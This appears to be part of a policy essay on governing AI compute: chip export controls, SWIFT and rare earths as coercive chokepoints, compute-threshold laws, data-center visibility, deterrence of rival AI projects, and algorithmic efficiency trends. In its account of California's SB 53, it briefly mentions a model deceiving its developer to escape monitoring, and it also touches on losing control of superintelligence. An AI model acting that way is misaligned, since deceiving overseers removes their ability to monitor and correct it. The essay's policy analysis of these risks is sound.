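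Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls probably hold China back while its factories struggle to make good AI chips in large numbers, but they probably also help China overcome that problem sooner. People who expect the most dangerous AI systems within a few years can therefore accept this drawback more easily than people who expect them in the 2040s. The dates given for China's first working EUV chips, 2028 to 2030, are a rough guide to how long the advantage could last.

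### Safety or rivalry

BIS has mostly justified the controls by citing rivalry with China. It said that the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict chips "critical for military advantage", and in January 2026 it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the first purpose of the Diffusion Rule was to preserve and extend American leadership in AI.

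Some of the controls also reflect safety concerns. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for foundries, mentions weapons of mass destruction as well as China's military. The May 2025 guidance treats training AI models for companies in embargoed countries as a warning sign of possible weapons use. The exemption for recommender systems is also roughly based on danger, since it covers software that ranks products but not software that writes code. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) links the November rule to growing concern about AI in hacking and the design of biological weapons.

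None of the rules limits what an American company may train in the United States, though rules meant mainly to prevent a catastrophe would have to cover dangerous training wherever it took place. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came closest to a general safety measure, since a stolen or exported model needs only a few dozen chips to run. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule abolished it.

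An American lead arguably serves safety indirectly, by giving American developers time to be careful without being overtaken. That works only if they use the time to be careful, and no export rule requires them to. BIS denies China chips whether or not Chinese developers take safety precautions, so China cannot get more chips by improving them.

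## How SWIFT and rare earths became tools of coercion

The American chip controls grew out of rivalry with China, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a control that governments adopt for safety. SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is a better test. The US government first used it to trace terrorists' money. Within twenty years, governments were also using it to cut off whole groups of Iranian and Russian banks from much of world finance. China now holds a similar power over rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and has used it to respond to American tariffs and chip controls.

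### How networks grow hubs

Weaponized interdependence depends on control of network hubs. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how hubs form. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to join the nodes that already have the most ties, because a messaging service is more useful when more banks already use it. A few nodes become hubs that handle most of the traffic, even if nobody planned it. Hubs tend to last because leaving one makes sense only if many others leave at the same time.

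Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub gains two powers. It can see the traffic that passes through (the panopticon effect), and it can deny others access (the chokepoint effect). Before the First World War, Britain dominated the cables and financial services behind world trade and made extensive plans to use them against its enemies' economies.

Farrell and Newman give two conditions for using these powers. A state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and it must have agencies and laws that can compel the hub's operator. American agencies collected huge amounts of internet traffic from companies in the United States but had few legal means to make those companies cut anyone off. Successive administrations also thought an open internet served American interests. The EU has SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's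 sanctions office, and it could block SWIFT's users only when its member states agreed unanimously.

Ereli calls compute "almost a textbook case" of both effects, which overstates what a chipmaker can see. SWIFT carries every message sent over its network, but a chip doesn't return to Nvidia after delivery, and it keeps working whatever Washington decides. Cloud companies are closer to SWIFT's position, since they know who rents their chips and can cut a customer off at once.

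### SWIFT

European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and should admit more institutions. This made access fairer, but it also made more banks dependent on SWIFT. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

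In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records, but SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT had to comply because it kept a copy in Virginia. The Treasury relied on a presidential order under American emergency powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The program stayed secret until 2006, and no judge reviewed the subpoenas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data*.

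In January 2010 SWIFT reorganized its system into separate European and American zones, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep the program going. The European Parliament rejected the first version and approved a revised one that July. The agreement limits searches to terrorism and its financing, and European reviewers regularly check a random sample of them. From December 2018 to November 2021 the Treasury answered 508 requests from Europe with 47,845 leads and volunteered another 10,884, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements and relied heavily on information from the Treasury and Europol, the EU's police agency.

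The first cut-off came in March 2012, when the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks under its sanctions. The declared aim, which the United States shared, was to stop Iran's nuclear program. An American pressure group had campaigned for the cut-off, and a Senate committee had backed a measure to allow sanctions on SWIFT itself. SWIFT (2012) called the cut-off an "extraordinary and unprecedented step". Iran's negotiators made reconnection a top priority, and many of the banks returned in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its program.

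In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, which the EU still supported. The US Treasury warned SWIFT that it would face sanctions unless it disconnected Iran's central bank and other listed banks by 4 November, according to FDD (2018), an American advocacy think tank. The EU resisted, but SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks in November. SWIFT calls the step "regrettable" and says it acted for the stability of the global financial system, but it cites no EU rule that required the suspension. The United States had achieved alone what it had needed the EU's help to do in 2012.

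After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU excluded seven Russian banks from SWIFT, effective 12 March, in coordination with the United States and Britain, according to Markets Media's *EU Excludes Key Russian Banks from SWIFT* (2022). The aim was now to weaken a country at war. An EU official said the EU chose the banks for their links to the state and the war effort. But it spared Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and Gazprombank so that European countries could keep paying for Russian gas and oil, according to Zhou (2022), a briefing for the Australian Parliament. Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, had suggested that cutting off every Russian financial institution could shrink the economy by 5 percent, as DLA Piper's *Explaining SWIFT and recent actions* notes. The EU added Belarusian banks later that March and more Russian ones in June 2022 and in 2025.

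### China's controls on rare earths

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. China can therefore disrupt the same industries that American and Dutch controls shut it out of.

| Control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
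| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for sales to the US military |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, some processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials; also foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

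China's December 2024 export ban followed new American limits on chip technology, and its April 2025 licensing rules followed Trump's tariffs. Officials decide each licence separately, so they learn who is buying the metals, which gives China some of the panopticon effect. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and in May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

The October 2025 rules went further by covering products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Under them, a German company could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a magnet to an American customer. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this to the control the United States has long claimed over foreign-made chips. China had copied the American method and applied it to a material that American industry needs.

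Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China then suspended the new rules for a year. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to lapse, China extended it by two months. On 24 November it did the same for its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organization, points out that China has paused restrictions aimed at the United States without dismantling its licensing system.

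Trump said in November 2026 that American rare-earth production would catch up with China's within ten months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) casts doubt on this and puts China's share of magnet production at 94 percent, without naming a source. It predicts that China will dominate the supply chain until at least 2030.

### The Nexperia dispute

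Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, citing "serious governance shortcomings" and the need to keep important technology in Europe, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*.

China responded by banning exports of Nexperia's chips from Dongguan, where a plant packages them. That plant had supplied about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers ran short of chips until both governments reversed their measures, as The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports. The Dutch suspended their order in November 2025.

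These chips are far from the technological frontier, and other companies make similar ones. The chips gave China leverage because carmakers couldn't quickly replace such a large supplier. Dutch officials, who also license ASML's exports, now know that a decision China dislikes could stop European car factories.

Nexperia remains split. A Dutch court still bars Wingtech from exercising most of its voting rights, and Nexperia's Chinese operation has rebuilt its own supply chain. The court-appointed managers want Wingtech to keep the Chinese business and outside investors to take a majority of the rest, which Wingtech calls expropriation. Nexperia's Dutch arm is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia companies and managers, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). In November 2026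 a Chinese court barred several of those companies and managers from selling shares or patents, and two weeks later the Dutch court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech.

### Would a chokepoint built for safety drift too?

SWIFT's history supports a general worry that officials who gain power over a chokepoint for a purpose few people reject, such as stopping terrorists, will later use it for others. Once they have the legal authority, the staff and a working method, each new use takes little extra effort, and earlier uses serve as precedents. A chokepoint for AI chips might drift in the same way from preventing catastrophes to winning trade disputes.

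AI hardware controls could become tools of coercion faster than SWIFT did. Banks built SWIFT for convenience, and nearly four decades passed before governments used it to cut off a country's banks. An international licensing system for chips would meet both of Farrell and Newman's conditions from the start, because governments would create it with legal authority and an agency to enforce it. American officials already use chip sales in trade bargaining.

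But drift isn't inevitable. The Treasury's tracing program has apparently stayed limited to terrorism for more than twenty years. The United States also gave up one of its hubs. Its contract with ICANN, the organization that manages internet domain names, gave it an implicit veto, but it let the contract end in 2016 after years of foreign pressure and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. SWIFT is also only one case, and scholars of coercion tend to study the hubs that governments have used for it, so their examples may make drift look more common than it is.

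A narrow purpose seems to have helped the tracing program. The 2010 agreement names terrorism and its financing, so reviewers can compare a search with that purpose. A vague purpose gives much less protection. SWIFT's neutrality prevents it from imposing sanctions of its own, but it may suspend service for security or resilience reasons, according to Banque de France's *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions* (2022). SWIFT gave a similar reason in 2018 when it suspended Iranian banks under American pressure. A chip control that allows refusals for "national security" could be interpreted just as broadly. A limit on training runs above a stated size would be harder to misuse, though governments could still lower the threshold.

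Sharing control among several parties helps only if they can refuse safely. In 2018 the EU had legal authority over SWIFT, but the United States could threaten SWIFT directly. The Dutch face similar pressure over ASML. A shared veto over AI chips would therefore need to protect the companies that carry out the decisions, as well as the governments that make them. Membership in an oversight body without a veto offers even less protection. The Russian and Chinese central banks have belonged to a forum on SWIFT's oversight since 2012, but the forum only shares information, and Russian banks lost access anyway.

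Published criteria make misuse easier to see. The EU named the Russian banks it cut off, so anyone could see that it had left out the two that mattered most for its energy supply, though publishing the list didn't prevent that exception. Criteria would limit misuse more if they also stated what a target must do to have the control lifted, as the nuclear deal did for Iran's banks. The American chip controls set no comparable conditions for Chinese developers.

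In *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* (2021), Farrell and Newman observe that many scholars had studied global networks as tools of efficiency rather than control. People who design safety controls could make a similar mistake by considering only the danger a control is meant to prevent.

### Can mutual chokepoints restrain both sides?

Some scholars expect interdependence to limit coercion. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that dependence in global networks tends to be mutual and that imbalances shrink over time. Nye also thought that states are less likely to launch cyberattacks on economies connected to their own, because the attacks would hurt them too. By the same reasoning, fear of losing China's refined metals might deter the United States from abusing its control of chips, and fear of losing American chips might deter China from cutting off metals.

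The truce gives this view some support. China extended the suspension of its metals ban eight days after the United States released its rule on renting chips abroad, although Beijing had warned of countermeasures. In the Nexperia dispute, both governments backed down within about two months. But both sides showed restraint only after they had done damage, and the latest extensions last two months each.

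Mutual restraint also protects only countries that have their own chokepoint. Farrell and Newman think the United States, the EU, increasingly China and perhaps a few others can exploit hubs. A country without refineries or chip factories has nothing to withhold in return.

For AI safety, the greater problem is that mutual chokepoints restrain justified controls as well as abusive ones. Suppose the United States refused to sell chips because it had good evidence that a Chinese project could cause a catastrophe. China could stop exporting magnets until the United States gave way. An agreement between the two governments would reduce this danger, because neither would have a reason to retaliate against a control it wanted.

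The restraint may not last. Farrell and Newman predicted that states would try to escape hubs that others had used against them. Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT years before they did it, which gave Russia time to look for alternatives. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. China is now trying to replace ASML's machines, while the United States is trying to replace China's refineries. If both succeed, neither will have much leverage left to deter the other.

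## Compute thresholds in law and the visibility of large data centers

Only a few governments can withhold chips or refined metals, but any legislature can regulate the companies that offer AI in its territory. Several now use a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so a compute threshold is a convenient trigger for a law.

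### Five laws with a training threshold

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft and share safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP a second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report their location and size. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reporting.

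The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is less dangerous than the training compute suggests, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

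California's SB 53 went back to a threshold of 10^26 and kept the Biden order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes any later training the developer adds to the original run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

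Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires a yearly independent audit of each large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

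| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Main duties | Revenue test | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Report training, security and test results to the government | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | None | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
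| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents in 15 days | $500 million for the framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but report incidents in 72 hours | $500 million for the framework | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | $500 million for the framework and audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

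California's legislature wrote in the law that it chose the revenue test to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." To meet industry opponents' concerns, lawmakers raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute, with a limit of $100 million, but later adopted California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

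Revenue shows which companies can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train the world's largest model and face only the lighter duties. The California legislature acknowledged a similar gap, noting that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

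The state penalties are also small. California and New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 percent of $500 million. New York's original limit was $10 million. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Agreement without a common authority

No treaty required these lawmakers to use training compute, and no international body can overrule them. Four of the five still chose 10^26, mostly by copying one another. The three state laws are so alike that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means nearly every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations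 on Frontier AI Systems*.

Legal compute thresholds leave authority more dispersed than the other controls considered so far. Under Wassenaar, Russia can block a new entry on the shared list, but no government can stop California from adopting a threshold or the EU from choosing a lower one. A lawmaker who abused this power could burden companies but couldn't cut another country off from computing.

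The power is so safe to disperse mainly because it is weak. None of the five laws requires a developer to ask permission before training. Illinois comes closest, since from 2027 large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model there without filing a statement of who they are and who owns them. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but by then the model exists. A Chinese developer with customers only in China is outside all of these laws. The state laws also exclude lawful activity of the US federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, so they would do little about a dangerous government project.

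The three states are subject to federal authority. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). All three laws leave room for such a standard by letting developers meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

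Only a handful of models exceeded the 10^26 FLOP threshold in mid-2026, but Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. From January 2027, a California state department must review the definitions in the state's law every year, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions itself.

### Why large data centers are hard to hide

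These laws depend on developers to report their own training runs, but outsiders can partly check the reports because large runs need large sites. The table shows what a developer would need to finish a run at each threshold in 100 days, assuming the H100 working rate used earlier. The power figures leave out storage, networking and cooling.

| Size of the run | H100s needed | Power | Price of the chips |
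| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 48 megawatts | $960 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 5 megawatts | $96 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 39 | 48 kilowatts | $1 million |

A training run at the American threshold needs a site that is hard to overlook. Its owner must buy nearly a billion dollars' worth of chips from one of a few sellers, get local permits, spend many months on construction, and usually apply for a grid connection long before the chips arrive. A run at the EU's threshold fits in a modest commercial data center, so European officials depend much more on the developer's honesty. American officials would have depended on it in the same way for biological models under Biden's order.

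Cooling equipment also makes large sites visible. AI chips release so much heat that much of this equipment stands outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts at Epoch AI use these images for the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database that opened in November 2025. They identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. From this they estimate the site's power use and then its computing power, and they compare the results with permits and company announcements. The first release covered thirteen of the largest American sites, with about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Intelligence agencies can presumably do much better than a small research institute using commercial images. But the other 85 percent was spread over sites that Epoch AI had not yet covered, many of them smaller.

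Outsiders still can't reliably count the chips at a site. Malaysia plans to collect power data from data centers, but it is "virtually impossible" to count AI chips from power use alone, according to a Tom's Hardware article cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Power use also can't show who is using the chips.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

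Most developers rent their chips, so cloud providers can often supply information that governments lack. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Under a similar duty, a cloud provider would check the identity and ownership of anyone who rents a very large amount of compute, keep records of use, and tell a government when a customer approaches a threshold. It wouldn't need to read the customer's data, because it already measures usage for billing.

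Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not adopted it when Trump took office. The department's November 2026 rule on remote access requires similar checks, but mainly to find Chinese customers.

Some operators know too little to carry out these checks. In a colocation data center, the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own chips, which they may rent to somebody the operator has never met. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of the Chinese customers of the country's data centers, and operators had never had to disclose them, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Most operators had also promised their clients confidentiality.

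Customer checks by cloud providers miss companies that train on their own chips. Google and Meta, two of the largest owners of AI compute, have no outside provider to report them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models while renting chips to other developers, so a duty to monitor customers would require them to monitor competitors.

### Local power over the sites

A data center needs land, water and electricity, so a state governor or even a town can stop one. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to block new data centers from connecting to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects waiting to join it. Applicants must disclose their power and water use, tax breaks and owners, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers.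 That is roughly forty times the power that all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026, so developers will probably never build most of these projects.

The audit could give Texas a better register of large computing sites than any national government has published. When the regulator earlier asked 377 data center companies to voluntarily disclose their water and power use, only 28 answered, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. But the directive may not cover data centers that generate all their own power or those in the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A developer who wanted to avoid attention could use either exception.

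Many voters want such limits. They favored restricting data centers in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures on the subject decided by 20 November 2026, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Their main concerns are electricity bills, water and noise. The Texas directive covers cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI, and it doesn't collect information about what a developer trains. Local restrictions can slow the growth of computing, but they can't single out dangerous projects, and a developer refused by one county can go to another.

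Malaysia is under pressure from abroad to regulate its data centers. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a law would make them disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government expects to put a data center bill to parliament in 2027. The chip requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls, so a data center using other chips would have none to declare. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026).

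On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data centers not to host them. Less than two weeks earlier, Johari had said he knew of no law under which to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit if it had bought the chips for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, in The Straits Times, quotes the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, as saying of the American rules, "We will comply". Malaysia has legal authority over its data centers but depends on American chips to fill them, so in practice it shares that authority with Washington.

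Trump also wants to bring more of the sites under American authority. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said on 20 November "we're not going to allow our companies to build" data centers abroad. WPXI's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that he also said companies could build there but would pay "a tremendous tax". He named no tax rate or legal basis and had not yet told his staff about the idea. Congress, not the president, has the power to tax.

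If Trump carried out this threat, American officials could inspect the sites more easily, and Chinese companies could not use American-owned data centers in Southeast Asia. But other governments would lose much of their physical control over American-owned compute. Europe could still regulate the sale of a model, but it would have fewer data centers to inspect or shut down.

### Deterrence between rival states

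If governments can find one another's largest AI projects, they can also threaten them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a deterrence strategy based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

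One argument for deterrence starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. A state that built it first and kept control of it might be able to dominate all others. If the state lost control of it, everyone could suffer. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. Large data centers are visible and vulnerable, so the threat of sabotage is believable. Each state therefore expects a bid for superintelligence to fail and doesn't make one.

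Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by stating which projects would provoke a response, building large data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. They rely on chip controls to stop terrorists, whom such threats would not deter, and want governments to track AI chips much as they track nuclear material.

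Under this proposal, no world authority decides who may build what, and no state has to trust another's promises. But only states that can disable a rival's data centers have a veto, probably the United States, China and perhaps a few others. Everyone else would depend on their judgment. The safeguard also requires nuclear-armed states to threaten each other with attack, and a mistaken or excessive response could start a war.

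In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough for deterrence to work. They can see chips and data centers but not a better algorithm, so they might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object to the nuclear comparison because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the retaliation devastating, while AI improves gradually and a disabled project might recover. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, accepts the basic idea of deterrence but argues that the line states must not cross has to be clearer and early enough to leave time to respond.

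Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence doesn't need perfect information, because a state planning a secret project can't be confident of hiding thousands of staff and enormous data centers from a rival's intelligence services. Nuclear powers have also lived with vague limits and made them clearer over time. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the alternatives worse, since a state racing for a monopoly would provoke its rivals anyway.

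Their reply is more convincing for the largest projects than for smaller ones. Two rivals could agree to treat any training run above a certain size as a warning sign, and they could probably find most of the sites of runs that use 10^26 FLOP or more. But ordinary commercial models already exceed 10^26, so crossing that threshold can't by itself justify an attack. Crossing a higher threshold would be a clearer sign of danger today, but that threshold would become less useful as algorithms improve. Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, which could eventually include a shared limit, but he gave no details.

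## Training with fewer or scattered chips

A compute threshold protects people only while dangerous abilities need more compute than the threshold allows. Gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so the pace of those gains determines how long a fixed threshold stays useful. Some developers are also trying decentralized training, in which chips at many sites train one model together over ordinary networks. If that worked at a large scale, a developer would no longer need a building that satellites can find.

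### How fast the required compute falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the required compute falls about threefold a year. They used more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted the next word of a text. They started from a scaling law:

prediction error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

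N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They then gave N and D a bonus that increased each year, as if newer models were larger and had read more text, and measured how fast it grew. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the bonus can be converted directly into compute saved. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as teaching it to reason step by step.

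Newer models score almost perfectly on older tests, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests of 179 models into a single capability score. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training method. On average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives about 4 and Llama 3.1 about 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

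Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a simpler method. For each of several levels on an index of AI tests, he found the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Each trend is based on only a few models, so the individual results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

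One commenter objected that the method is unreliable because its results are so scattered, and that developers may train newer models for the tests. But the commenter also expected the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year, so the disagreement was more about the method than the answer.

Scher measured catch-up, in which a developer repeats an ability that another has already demonstrated. Followers know that the goal is achievable, can read about the leader's methods and can train on its model's answers. The catch-up rate is probably more relevant for predicting how abilities spread than the rate at which better algorithms help the leaders advance, and the two may differ.

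Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. The article attributes much of the progress to better training data rather than new algorithms.

Small developers may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating such results to 10^23 FLOP gives an average efficiency improvement of only 2.23-fold a year. However, 10^23 FLOP is 100,000 times the compute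 of the largest experiments.

### Sixteen chips for a year

A group that buys 16 H100s at $25,000 each spends $400,000, and the chips draw about 20 kilowatts. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips allows a Chinese company almost fifty times as many. At the rate assumed earlier, 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, the 16 chips supply about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

A model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, is out of the group's reach by a factor of 133. If the required compute falls by the same factor every year, the wait is

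years = ln(required FLOP ÷ 1.5 × 10^23) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The table gives the wait for a model of this size and for one at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The training run would then take another year.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait for a 2 × 10^25 model | Wait for a 10^26 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.23-fold | 6.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 3-fold | 4.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
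| 16-fold | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

In Scher's data, the compute needed to roughly match GPT-4's score on the index fell about 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold in total, between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and July 2025. By a rough estimate based on that trend, 16 H100s could have trained a model with a similar score by mid-2025. Such a model might not match GPT-4 at everything, and the index is biased toward newer models because it includes tasks that nobody trained for in 2023.

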